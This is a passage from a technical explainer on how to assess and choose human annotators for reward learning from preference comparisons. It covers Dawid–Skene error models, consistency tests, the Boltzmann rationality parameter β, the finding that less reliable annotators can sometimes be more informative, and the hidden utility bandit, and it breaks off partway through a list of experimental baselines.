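Huang and colleagues applied the method to MultiPref, the dataset with both expert and crowdworker labels, counting a tie as a third possible label. They scored each annotator by averaging the correct-answer entries of the confusion matrix, so random answers would score 0.33. Most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.65. A few fell below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to their having labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. An algorithm that selected annotators by these scores would therefore reject some people because they had labelled few pairs.

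The second dataset in the paper, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated a label's position in the list as if it identified a person. The six positions scored between 0.48 and 0.70, which the researchers take as a sign of real differences in annotation behaviour. The differences could also come from how the dataset orders its labels, and either way a developer can't use them to decide whom to ask.

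### What the Dawid–Skene method needs

The method needs overlapping labels. If every pair has just one label, as in much of the summarization work, there is nothing to compare. If two groups of annotators have no labelled pairs in common, the method also can't reliably place them on a common scale.

Labellers' errors must also be independent given the correct answer. Close pairs break this condition because everyone is more likely to get them wrong. Suppose three careful laypeople (β = 1) label an even mix of pairs with reward gaps of 0.25 and 3. Each is right 76% of the time, but they agree so often on the easy pairs that the method would estimate their accuracy at 82%. A confusion matrix has no term for the reward gap, although Huang and colleagues write that their scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons. The same layperson would score 73% on pairs with a gap of 1 and 95% on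 pairs with a gap of 3, so a developer who gives the hardest pairs to the best people will make those people look worse. A shared habit, such as preferring longer answers, also breaks independence, and the method will count the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Finally, the majority must be better than chance. The data fit equally well if every true label and every annotator's accuracy is reversed, so Ana, Ben and Cara could instead be right 5%, 28% and 28% of the time. Starting from the majority vote makes the method favour the original solution, but on some subjects the reversed one would be correct. Suppose two hurried workers each choose the fluent but wrong answer about a medicine 80% of the time, and the doctor chooses the correct one 98% of the time. The method would estimate the workers' accuracy at 80% and the doctor's at 2%. On questions of value, an annotator who receives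 a low estimate may simply hold a minority view.

### Asking the same person twice

To avoid relying on anyone else's opinion, a developer can repeat some pairs and check whether an annotator gives the same answer. Liu and colleagues propose this as an alternative to expert checks. They assume that a careful annotator's two answers differ with probability δ/2, and that a careless annotator tosses a new coin each time. The two answers then match with probability

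½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is always careful matches 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches 86% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 107 repeated pairs, compared with the 440 expert-checked pairs in the earlier example. In the paper's own calculations on two of its datasets, repetition is also better across a wide range of sample sizes, especially where most pairs are close.

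However, those calculations use assumed values of δ rather than values measured by asking people the same question twice, and the advantage depends on δ being small, which it may not be. If a pair is close because different people have firm but opposite preferences, a careful annotator will give the same answer again. But a pair can also be close because each person wavers, as the Boltzmann model assumes. A careful annotator who picks the better answer with probability p then repeats an answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% when p is 90% and 52% when p is 60%. An expert of the same ability would agree with the annotator at the same rates, so repetition would be cheaper than expert checks but no more informative.

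Showing annotators the same comparison twice detects random answering but not systematic errors. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, and so will one who judges medical answers by firm opinions without any medical knowledge. An annotator who always picks the first answer will also pass, unless the developer reverses the order of the answers the second time.

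Ghafouri and colleagues define four consistency measures, including this reversal. The first three in the table each measure the share of items on which an annotator gives the same answer under two conditions. For ratings on a 100-point scale, two scores within about 15 points count as the same answer.

| Measure | What the developer varies | What low consistency suggests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
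| Temporal | The occasion | No real opinion | Tested on PRISM |
| Framing | The wording | An opinion made up on the spot | Tested on PluriHarms |
| Order | Which answer comes first | Careless choice or anchoring | Proposed |
| Cross-item | The item, within one value such as privacy; measured as a correlation | No settled position | Proposed |

PRISM is a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points, and one annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no real opinion and 14 as opinions made up on the spot. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, these examples of instability don't show how common it is. The classification also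 depended partly on whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about, which helps explain why every inconsistent rating of a greeting was classified as showing no real opinion.

The framing test used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. It compared ratings for three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of the 281 observations and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator scored one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and another 0. The test is better evidence of how often wording matters because it includes the consistent ratings, but it covers only three pairs of requests.

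The paper suggests combining all four measures into one reliability score, either by taking a weighted average or by using the lowest. It leaves open whether filtering or weighting by such scores improves a reward model. It also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation in consistency. If that holds more widely, developers can't screen for consistency when hiring and will have to measure it from annotators' answers.

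An annotator could pass every consistency test and still interpret the question differently from everyone else. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". To detect this, a developer would have to interview annotators about how they read the instructions, or test statistically whether an item works differently for different groups.

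### When nobody labels anything twice

Some of the largest sources of preference data allow none of these checks. Chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. The company cannot choose the user's question, and it cannot ask the user to answer again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest drawing the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If careful judges prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user who pays attention a share η of the time will choose it with probability

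½ + η(μ − ½).

A user who chooses both models equally often is probably clicking at random. The algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, much as the Dawid–Skene method alternates between labels and error rates. The algorithm needs a long history for each user: with μ at 60%, it would take about 265 clicks to tell a fully attentive user from a random one with a 5% chance of error either way.

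The method also requires a value for μ from another source. Cai and Li show that a fully attentive user produces the same data when μ is 0.6 as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 does when μ is 1, because the clicks depend only on the product η(μ − ½). They suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate μ. With fifty labels, the standard error of μ would be about 7 percentage points, which is large when μ is only 10 points above chance. An error in μ changes every user's estimated attentiveness by the same factor, so the ranking of users stays the same even if the values are wrong. But the method would still rate attentive users as careless if they prefer the weaker model's style or ask questions that both models answer equally well.

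### Estimating β

An accuracy or a consistency rate applies only to the mix of pairs that produced it. Selection algorithms based on the Boltzmann model need β, which is supposed to predict an annotator's accuracy at any reward gap. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it by asking about the same pair many times. If P is the rate at which an annotator chooses the worse item, the estimate is

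β̂ = ln(1/P − 1).

This is the Boltzmann formula solved for βΔ. The hurried worker chooses the worse answer 38% of the time at a gap of 1, and ln(1/0.38 − 1) is about 0.5, which is this worker's β. At any other gap, β̂ is β multiplied by the gap, so a developer who knows the gap can divide by it to recover β. If the gap is unknown, using the same pair for every annotator still puts all the estimates on the same scale. The formula also requires knowing which item is worse, so someone has to supply one reliable answer. A simulated annotator can answer the same question two hundred times independently, but a person will remember their earlier answers.

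Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated annotators with β values of 0.01 and 1.0. They ran a random policy for 1,000 steps, estimated both values, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger equalled 1. Over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, which the paper describes as accurate. The square root of 0.061 is about 0.25, a reasonable error for a β of 1.0 but 25 times the other true value. Whenever the better annotator gets the higher estimate, rescaling sets that estimate to exactly 1, its true value, so all the error is in the estimate for the annotator with β = 0.01. If the mean covers both annotators, the typical error on the smaller value would be nearer 0.35.

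Such an error matters when the gaps between items are large. In the paper's main example, the items differ by up to 7 points. At that gap, an annotator with β = 0.01 is right 52% of the time, and one with β = 0.26 is right 86% of the time. The procedure can therefore make someone who answers almost at random look like a useful annotator. If all the gaps are small, the error is harmless, because both annotators answer almost at random. Very small values of β are also inherently hard to measure. At a gap of 1, it would take about 160,000 answers to estimate a β of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005.

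### Why β needs an anchor

Doubling every β and halving every reward leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged, so labels alone can determine the ratios between β values and between reward gaps, but not the scale of either. Comparing two annotators on the same pair cancels the reward gap and gives the ratio of their β values. Comparing one annotator's answers on two pairs cancels β and gives the ratio of the reward gaps. To set the scale, the developer has to assign a value to one β or one reward gap as an anchor.

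Combining β values and rewards from different scales can cause large errors. In another experiment, Freedman and colleagues treat three kinds of COVID-19 test as annotators and derive their β values from published sensitivities: 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test. At a reward gap of 1, these values give plausible accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%. But the experiment places patients with no symptoms 7.5 points above patients with a fever, and at that gap even the symptom survey would be right 94% of the time. The β values and the rewards appear to be on different scales, which would make the cheap survey seem far more reliable than it is.

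Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimated β from real labels. They turned the PRISM ratings into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and gave each group a separate β for each topic. They then estimated these values jointly with the reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. This required an anchor, so they set β to 1 for all 14 groups in the first topic.

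This fixes the scale, but it also assumes that all the groups are equally reliable in that topic. Fixing a single value, such as one group's β in one topic, would have been enough because all the groups judge the same underlying reward, so the other 13 restrictions are assumptions about the annotators. If the first topic were medicine, the doctors and the hurried workers would both get a β of 1, and the selection algorithm would have no basis for choosing the doctors. The damage should be largely confined to that topic, since the labels still determine the ratios between groups elsewhere. Some would spread to the reward estimate, because the model would pool good and bad annotators in the first topic as if they were equally reliable.

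Sampling error is another problem, because the 308 combinations of group and topic average about 137 comparisons each, and rare combinations have fewer. Each estimate also describes a group rather than a person, and people within a group may differ from each other as much as the groups do.

Liu, Shi and Sun tested the effect of errors in β in a simulation with 20 annotators. The true values lay between 0 and 2, and they added random errors of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the values used for selection. Performance remained stable, which is encouraging because errors that large scramble the ranking of annotators. But all the errors were upward, so the test doesn't cover cases where the algorithm fails to select a good annotator because their estimated β is too low. As the paper describes it, the errors also affected only the selection step, whereas a real project would use the same wrong values to fit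 the reward model too.

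## Can a less reliable annotator be more informative?

Barnett and colleagues found that a developer can often learn more by sending a comparison to a less reliable annotator than to the one with the highest estimated β. Suppose answer A is slightly better than answer B. An annotator who never errs picks A every time, just as they would if A were far better. An annotator who sometimes confuses close answers will occasionally pick B, and the developer can infer from those mistakes that the gap is small. Whether a developer can use this depends on what the reward model has to learn and on why the annotator makes mistakes.

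### How the algorithm chooses an annotator

Barnett and colleagues, who presented their method at a workshop on AI safety in February 2023, describe each item by a list of features φ and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ. A restaurant's reward might be its cleanliness times one weight plus its spiciness times another. The developer doesn't know the weights, and starts with a belief that gives a probability to every possible set of them. Annotators follow the Boltzmann model, with w·(φᵢ − φⱼ) as the reward gap between items i and j. After each answer, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

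P(w | answer) = P(answer | w, β) × P(w) / P(answer).

Weights that made the answer likely gain probability and the others lose it. The algorithm then needs a measure of how wrong a belief is. Barnett and colleagues try two, writing w* for the true weights:

- mean squared error, the average of ‖w − w*‖² over the belief, which measures how far the belief lies from the truth
- log loss, −log P(w*), which measures how little probability the belief gives to the truth

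The developer knows neither w* nor the answer in advance, so the algorithm averages over both, using the current belief. Each step runs as follows:

1. Draw two items at random.
2. For each annotator, work out what the belief would be after each possible answer, and how large its error would be on average.
3. Average the two errors, weighting each by how likely the annotator is to give that answer.
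4. Ask the annotator with the lowest result, and update the belief with their actual answer.

The algorithm repeats this until the belief is narrow enough. It treats every annotator as equally expensive and looks only one question ahead.

A small example shows why the choice changes as the developer learns. Take the doctor (β = 4), the careful layperson (β = 1) and the hurried worker (β = 0.5), and two possible states of knowledge. In one, the developer thinks A is equally likely to be 1 point better than B or 1 point worse. In the other, the developer knows A is better, but thinks the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Both beliefs have a variance of 1, and the expected mean squared error is just twice the variance that remains after the answer. One answer reduces it by these amounts on average:

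| Annotator | Unsure which answer is better | Unsure how much better A is |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, β = 4 | 93% | 0.9% |
| Careful layperson, β = 1 | 21% | 9.2% |
| Hurried worker, β = 0.5 | 6% | 4.7% |

The doctor is by far the best of the three annotators to ask when the developer doesn't know which answer is better, but the worst when only the size of the gap is in doubt. The doctor would pick A 98% of the time if the gap were 1 and nearly always if it were 3, so the doctor's choice is little help in telling the two gaps apart. The layperson's choice is more useful, because the layperson would pick A 73% of the time if the gap were 1 and 95% if it were 3. Log loss ranks the annotators in the same order in both columns.

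### Why not volume removal?

Barnett and colleagues rejected an existing criterion from work on query selection. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose the comparisons that would remove the most volume from the space of possible rewards. Volume here means total probability before rescaling, which shrinks with each answer because the answer multiplies the probability of every w by a number between 0 and 1.

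Barnett and colleagues object that a higher β removes more volume without necessarily making the belief more accurate. This is true of the version in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), which simplifies the Boltzmann formula to speed up computation. In that version, weights that agree with the answer keep all their probability, and weights that disagree have theirs multiplied by exp(−β × gap). A higher β always removes more volume, so the criterion would pick the most rational annotator at every step, even when the developer could already predict the answer.

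With the exact formula, the criterion fails in the opposite direction. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that volume removal is greatest when every answer is equally likely whatever the true weights are, as in a comparison between two identical options. By the same reasoning, an annotator who tosses a coin on every pair would get the highest possible score. Barnett and colleagues' objection therefore applies to one version of the criterion, but neither version is useful for choosing annotators.

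The remedy in *Asking Easy Questions* is information gain, which subtracts the annotator's own uncertainty from the developer's:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer now − uncertainty about the answer if w were known.

If an annotator answers by tossing a coin, the answer is completely uncertain in both terms, so the gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the developer already knows that A is better and the annotator is perfect, because the answer is certain in both terms. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal, both in simulation and with people teaching robots.

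The log-loss rule chooses annotators by information gain, the same criterion used to choose pairs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) note in *Human irrationality* that expected log loss equals the entropy of the updated belief, so the annotator with the lowest expected log loss is also the one expected to provide the most information.

### Where the information comes from

Barnett and colleagues demonstrate the effect by computing the best β for many different beliefs. Fisher information, which their paper does not use, explains it more directly. One answer gives information

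β²p(1 − p)

about the reward gap Δ, where p is the chance of choosing the better item. Raising β has two opposing effects. It makes the annotator's choices respond more sharply to the gap, which is the β² term. But it also makes the answer easier to predict, and p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. The table gives the result for a gap of 1, and the number of answers a developer would need for two different purposes.

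| β | Chance of a correct answer | Information about the gap | Answers needed to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 | Answers needed for the majority to be right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 | about 85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 240 | 7 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 | 3 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.005 | about 22,000 | 1 |

The annotator with β = 2 is the best in the table for measuring the gap, and the one with β = 10 is worse than the hurried worker. At this gap, the annotator with β = 10 makes one mistake in about 22,000 answers, and the developer can't estimate the size of the gap until some mistakes appear. For finding out which item is better, more reliable annotators are more useful, as expected, and a single answer from the annotator with β = 10 is enough.

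An annotator's label gives the most information about the gap when βΔ is about 2.4, meaning the annotator is right about 92% of the time. The peak is at the same value for test items, where the unknown was β instead of the gap.

The ideal β is therefore 2.4 divided by the gap, so the best person to ask changes from pair to pair. At a gap of 0.25, the ideal β is 9.6, and the doctor's answer carries about 13 times as much information as the layperson's. At a gap of 3, it is 0.8, and even the hurried worker's answer carries nearly 400 times as much information as the doctor's. Reliability also depends on the pair. An answer is most informative when the annotator has about a nine in ten chance of being right on the pair in question, and less informative when the annotator would be wrong a third of the time or never wrong.

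The calculations by Barnett and colleagues fit this pattern. They find that a higher β is always better when the belief is symmetric around zero, meaning that the developer has no idea which item is better. A higher β is also better when the belief is very broad, since a reliable answer can rule out many possibilities at once. A lower β is better when the belief is narrow and lies to one side of zero.

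Chan and colleagues had already noticed the underlying principle in people who demonstrate a task instead of comparing outputs. They proved that for some choices between two actions, an observer can learn everything about the reward from a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour but nothing from a perfectly rational person's. If one action is always better, the rational person takes it however much better it is. The proof assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of each choice, which would take unlimited observations. But in their simulations of small decision problems, with only 30 observed steps, the observer also learned more from people with β = 10 than from perfectly rational ones.

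*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) established the corresponding result for comparisons. With unlimited data, Boltzmann-distributed answers determine the sizes of the reward gaps, whereas error-free answers determine only the order of the rewards. Later theoretical work on choosing annotators also found that the most rational annotator is not always the most informative.

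### The convergence theorem

Barnett and colleagues prove that the belief will eventually settle on the true weights, given an unlimited number of random pairs, annotators whose β is positive and finite, and a starting belief that gives the true weights some probability.

The proof compares the true weights with any wrong set. Each answer changes the ratio between their probabilities, and on average the change favours the true weights by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their predictions differ. This is positive whenever the wrong weights predict different answer rates, so over many answers the probability of the wrong weights falls towards zero. At β = 0, both sets predict random answers and the divergence is zero. At infinite β, it is zero whenever both sets agree on which item is better, so a perfect annotator could never help the developer tell a set of weights from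 the same set doubled.

The pairs also have to vary enough. If every pair of restaurants were equally spicy, no answer would reveal how much spiciness matters.

The theorem holds however the developer picks annotators, so it does not favour active selection. Choosing annotators at random, or always asking the same person with β = 1, would eventually reach the same weights. Showing that active selection helps requires an experiment or a calculation of how quickly each method reaches them.

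### The restaurant experiment

The experiment in the paper simulates a restaurant recommender. Each restaurant has three features: cleanliness from 1 to 10, spiciness from 1 to 10, and whether it is vegan-friendly. The true weights lie between −10 and 10, and the starting belief is uniform over a grid of values in this range. The 21 simulated annotators have β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Each run of the algorithm uses 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants, and the researchers did 100 runs, each with new true weights.

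They compared the two versions of their rule with three simple policies: always ask the annotator with the highest β, ask one at random, or always ask the one with β = 1. All methods used the same pairs. Both versions of the rule beat all three policies, and each version did best on the measure it was designed to minimize. The rule selected a high β at first and lower values as the belief narrowed, as in the earlier example. The algorithm first queries reliable annotators to learn which restaurants are better, then less reliable ones to learn by how much.

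The scale of the rewards makes the result less relevant to real annotators than it seems. With weights up to 10 and features that differ by up to 9 points, the typical (root-mean-square) reward gap between two random restaurants is about 30. At that gap, an annotator with β = 0.2, the lowest value in the pool above zero, is right 99.8% of the time. The information formula peaks at a β of about 0.08, lower than any in the pool except the coin-tosser's. So the experiment mostly compares annotators who make almost no mistakes with annotators who make slightly more. By contrast, *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which combines answers from simulated crowds, mostly gives its annotators error rates of 15% to 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study observed in people.

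The comparison also lacks a stronger baseline, such as always asking an annotator with a low β, or starting with the highest β and switching to a low one after twenty questions. Either rule would need almost no computation. Without such a baseline, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the step-by-step calculation and how much from not relying on the most rational annotator.

### When only the ranking matters

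Both of the paper's error measures penalize a belief for getting the sizes of the weights wrong. If the learned weights were double the true ones, the recommender would rank every pair of restaurants correctly but could still have a large mean squared error. Bıyık and Sadigh instead score a reward by the angle between the learned and true weights, because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves every preference unchanged. That measure would remove any advantage from learning the overall scale of the weights. More generally, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) recommends choosing questions by the error measure that matters for the task.

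A developer needs to know how much better one answer is than another when the AI system has to take risks. Suppose annotators rank answer A above B and B above C, and the system can either give B or take an even chance of producing A or C. The better choice depends on whether B is closer in value to A or to C. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that even error-free comparisons are not enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain outcomes. Chatbot training depends less on the sizes of these gaps, since a reward model that ranks all answers correctly can already improve a policy, as Nishimori and colleagues proved.

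The sizes of gaps can also help with ranking when annotators never compare the items directly. Suppose some pairs differ only in correctness and others only in style. Annotators who never err would always prefer the correct answer and the stylish one, so the developer couldn't tell whether a stylish wrong answer beats a plain correct one. An annotator with β = 1 who picks the correct answer 88% of the time and the stylish one 62% of the time reveals gaps of 2 and 0.5, so the plain correct answer should be preferred. However, the developer could instead ask a perfect annotator to compare a stylish wrong answer with a plain correct one, and a single reply would settle it.

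This points to a larger weakness in the surprising result, which is that it depends on drawing pairs at random. In the linear model, β is always multiplied by the difference in features. The doctor comparing two restaurants 1 point apart in cleanliness therefore provides exactly the same information about the weight on cleanliness as the layperson comparing two restaurants 4 points apart. More generally, the doctor can provide any information the layperson can if given a closer pair. A developer who can choose the pairs as well as the people would therefore need the less reliable annotator only to save money, as long as close enough pairs exist.

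Barnett and colleagues suggest improving their rule further by combining it with query selection, but this may remove much of the reason to ask less rational annotators. A drawback of close pairs is that people find them harder to judge, so Bıyık and colleagues designed their method to avoid such questions.

More reliable annotators produced better results in experiments that measured how well a trained system performs its task, rather than how accurately it learned the reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, trained simulated robots on comparisons from several kinds of simulated annotator. Two leading algorithms did fairly well with annotators who never erred (infinite β), and often did poorly with annotators who had a β of 1. Both algorithms use a learning model with the same form as the Boltzmann model, so assuming the wrong kind of error doesn't fully explain the poor results.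 Lee and colleagues did not test values between 1 and infinity, and the best β could lie there.

### Lapses carry no information

So far, every mistake has come from the two items being close. People also make mistakes for unrelated reasons, such as clicking the wrong button or losing concentration. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an influential early paper on learning from comparisons, allowed for this by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, on the grounds that human error doesn't fall to zero even when one option is much better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the earlier paper did not explain the choice of 10%, and describes how to fit the rate to data instead.

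A higher rate of lapses can never make an annotator more informative. A developer could imitate an annotator who lapses by randomly flipping some of a more careful annotator's answers, and random flips cannot add information about the reward. The same argument doesn't apply to β. To turn the doctor's answers into the layperson's, the developer would have to flip more of them on close pairs than on lopsided ones, which requires already knowing the gaps. The extra information comes from this dependence on the gap. Skalse and colleagues similarly warn that many other kinds of noise do not reveal the sizes of gaps as Boltzmann noise does.

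If annotators flip a share ε of their answers at random, the information about the gap becomes

(1 − 2ε)²β²p²(1 − p)² / (P(1 − P)),

where P = ε + (1 − 2ε)p is the rate at which they choose the better item after the flips. At a gap of 1, this gives:

| β | No flips | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

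The 5% column is equivalent to the 2017 assumption of 10% random answers. Every row falls as flips increase, but the doctor's falls fastest because at this gap the doctor makes a closeness error only 2% of the time, and the developer can't tell those errors from lapses. If everybody lapses equally often, this strengthens the case for asking less rational annotators about the size of a gap. But if one annotator's low accuracy comes from lapses, that annotator is worse for every purpose.

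Accuracy alone does not distinguish annotators who make mistakes because the options are close from those who lapse at random. At a gap of 1, an annotator with β = 1 and no lapses is right 73% of the time, and so is one with β = 10 who flips 27% of their answers. The first provides 0.20 units of information about the gap and the second practically none. A developer could tell them apart by testing them on obvious pairs, where errors due to closeness disappear but lapses remain.

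Mistaking lapses for errors caused by the items being close in value can badly distort the reward. Suppose the doctor flips 5% of answers and the developer assumes no flips. On a pair with a gap of 3, the doctor chooses the better item 95% of the time. A Boltzmann annotator with β = 4 would do that only if the gap were 0.74, so the developer infers a gap of 0.74 instead of 3.

It is hard to say how often real annotators lapse. In OpenAI's summarization work, researchers agreed more often on easy comparisons than on hard ones, so closeness matters. But even on the easiest they agreed only about 80% of the time, well below the rate the Boltzmann model predicts for obvious pairs. The easiest comparisons may still have been fairly close, or the researchers may have lapsed or wanted different things from a summary.

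### What the developer must already know

The method is most sensitive to errors in β when it is used to measure the sizes of gaps. If a layperson's β is 1 but the developer believes it is 2, the developer will estimate every gap from that person's answers at half its true size. This would not change the estimated ranking if that person had judged every pair. It might change the ranking under active selection, which gives different pairs to different people, because gaps measured by one annotator would be too small relative to gaps measured by another. In the test by Freedman and colleagues, nearly all the error in the estimates of β was in the estimate for the less reliable annotator, whose β matters most here.

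Using the wrong kind of model may do more harm than using the wrong β. When Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases, such as shortsightedness, and interpreted their behaviour as Boltzmann-rational, the result could be worse than keeping the starting belief. Modelling the right type of bias with an inaccurate parameter still gave much better results in many cases. For annotators, this suggests that a developer should worry less about the exact value of β than about whether mistakes become rarer as the gap between the options grows.

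Barnett and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They assume that each β is known and constant, and suggest letting it vary so that an annotator can be better on some subjects than others. They leave nonlinear reward models to future work. At every step, the algorithm computes an expected error over the whole belief for every annotator, which is manageable for three weights. But a grid with 21 values per weight has 9,261 points for three weights and about 17 trillion for ten, and a language model has billions of weights. A practical version would therefore need an approximation, such as several reward models trained side by side.

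All the annotators in the experiment are simulated and follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, so the results cannot show whether real people's mistakes are this informative. The simulated annotators also share a single set of weights, which is an odd assumption for restaurants because people's tastes differ. If two-thirds of diners love spicy food and one-third can't stand it, the algorithm would treat the minority's answers as mistakes and estimate that everybody finds spicy and mild restaurants about equally good.

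## When is an annotator's answer worth its cost?

A developer who only wants to measure a reward gap can compare annotators by dividing the information in one answer by its price. On a very close pair, information is proportional to β², so an answer from the doctor in the earlier example (β = 4) is worth up to 16 times the price of one from the careful layperson (β = 1). At a gap of 1, the doctor's answer is worth only 1.4 times as much as the layperson's, and at a gap of 3 it is worth almost nothing.

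An annotator's answer is worth paying for only if it could change what the system does. The rule Barnett and colleagues proposed ignores prices. It also rewards any answer that makes the estimate more accurate, even if the developer would act the same way without it.

### The hidden utility bandit

Freedman and colleagues built both considerations into a model called the hidden utility bandit, which they first posted in 2023 and published in revised form in a machine learning journal in 2026. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, sees the payout after each play, and has to balance trying each machine against playing the best one so far. In the hidden version, the system sees what comes out of the machine but has to ask people what it is worth.

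The model has these parts:

- items, each with a hidden reward (its "utility")
- options (or "arms"), each of which produces items at random with fixed but unknown probabilities
- annotators, each with a known β and a known price, who all judge by the same hidden reward
- a query profile, which gives the probability that each pair of items comes up for comparison
- a discount factor γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay

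At each step the system either picks an option or pays an annotator. If it picks an option, it observes the resulting item and earns a reward it cannot observe. If it pays an annotator, it observes a randomly drawn pair and which of the two the annotator prefers. The goal is to maximize the discounted total of rewards minus prices. Even when an answer is free, the system forgoes the reward it could have earned on that step by picking an option.

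### Recommending papers

The paper's main example is a system that recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. The items are three types of paper. Benchmark papers are worth 5 points to the student, theory papers 1, and application papers 8, but suppose the system treats 6 as a possible value for application papers. These numbers are arbitrary.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Average if application papers are worth 8 | Average if they are worth 6 |
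|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

ICLR is the best recommendation if application papers are worth 8, and ICML if they are worth 6. The recommendation changes at about 6.3. The three types of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so to choose correctly the system needs the size of a gap between their values as well as their order.

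The experiments use γ = 0.99, so an extra point at every future step is worth 100 points now. Suppose the system knows everything except whether application papers are worth 8 or 6, and considers the two equally likely. ICLR then has the higher expected value, at 5.8 points against 5.4. Always recommending ICLR is right if application papers are worth 8, but loses 0.2 points a step if they are worth 6. Knowing the true value would therefore gain 0.1 points a step on average, or about 10 points in total. Each question uses up a step worth 5.8 points, so the system should ask if one question would settle the matter, but not if it would take two.

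None of the professors in the example, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50, can settle it with one answer. The professor with β = 50 will prefer application papers whether the gap over benchmark papers is 3 or 1. The professor with β = 0.01 will prefer them 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.25% if it is 1. Distinguishing those rates with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 108,000 answers. Even a professor with β = 1 would need to answer about 24 times, at a cost of well over 100 points. In this case the system should recommend ICLR without asking anyone.

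Freedman and colleagues use the example to argue that a noisier professor is sometimes more informative. This is true of the professor with β = 0.01, but each answer gives so little information that the advantage makes no practical difference.

### How Active Teacher Selection plans ahead

Freedman and colleagues' algorithm, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), approximates this kind of calculation at every step. It first rewrites the bandit as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for problems in which a system must act without seeing the full state of the world. The hidden state consists of the items' rewards and the options' probabilities, and it never changes. The system can choose any option, which earns that option's expected reward, or any annotator, which costs that annotator's price. The system's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state,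 changes from step to step.

Solving such a problem exactly would usually take too long, so ATS uses a tree search called POMCPOW, which simulates possible futures:

1. Draw one possible state from the current belief, such as "application papers are worth 6, and ICLR publishes 80% of them".
2. Simulate an action in that world and the item or answer it would produce. Continue with further actions up to a fixed depth.
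3. Estimate the value of everything after that by assuming that the system keeps picking whichever option then looks best.
4. Repeat for many possible states, concentrating on promising actions, and average the results for each action.
5. Take the action with the highest average, update the belief with what happens, and start again.

Asking a question yields no reward on the step when it is asked, so it is worthwhile only if the simulated futures that follow contain enough better choices to make up for that loss. Looking several steps ahead matters because ten noisy answers could change the recommendation even when a single one could not. In that case, an algorithm that looked only one answer ahead and considered only the recommendation would assign that answer zero value and never start asking.

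With unlimited simulations, ATS would choose the best possible action at each step. Freedman and colleagues give no such guarantee for a limited number of simulations and rely on experiments instead. They also derive an upper bound on the number of questions needed, r(1 − p)/(pκ), where r is the number of correct answers required, p the worst annotator's accuracy and κ the desired confidence. This bound cannot be right as stated, because it falls as the desired confidence rises.

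### The experiments

Freedman and colleagues created 20 versions of the paper-recommendation task with different rewards and different mixes of papers, but the same three professors. They ran each algorithm 25 times on each task, for 1,000 steps a run. Questions were free apart from the lost step. The alternatives to ATS were:

- choosing conferences at random, or choosing at random among conferences and professors
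- a fixed schedule, which explores for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimates the rewards once, and then recommends the conference that looks best for the rest of the run
- a version of ATS that decides when to ask but is assigned a random professor

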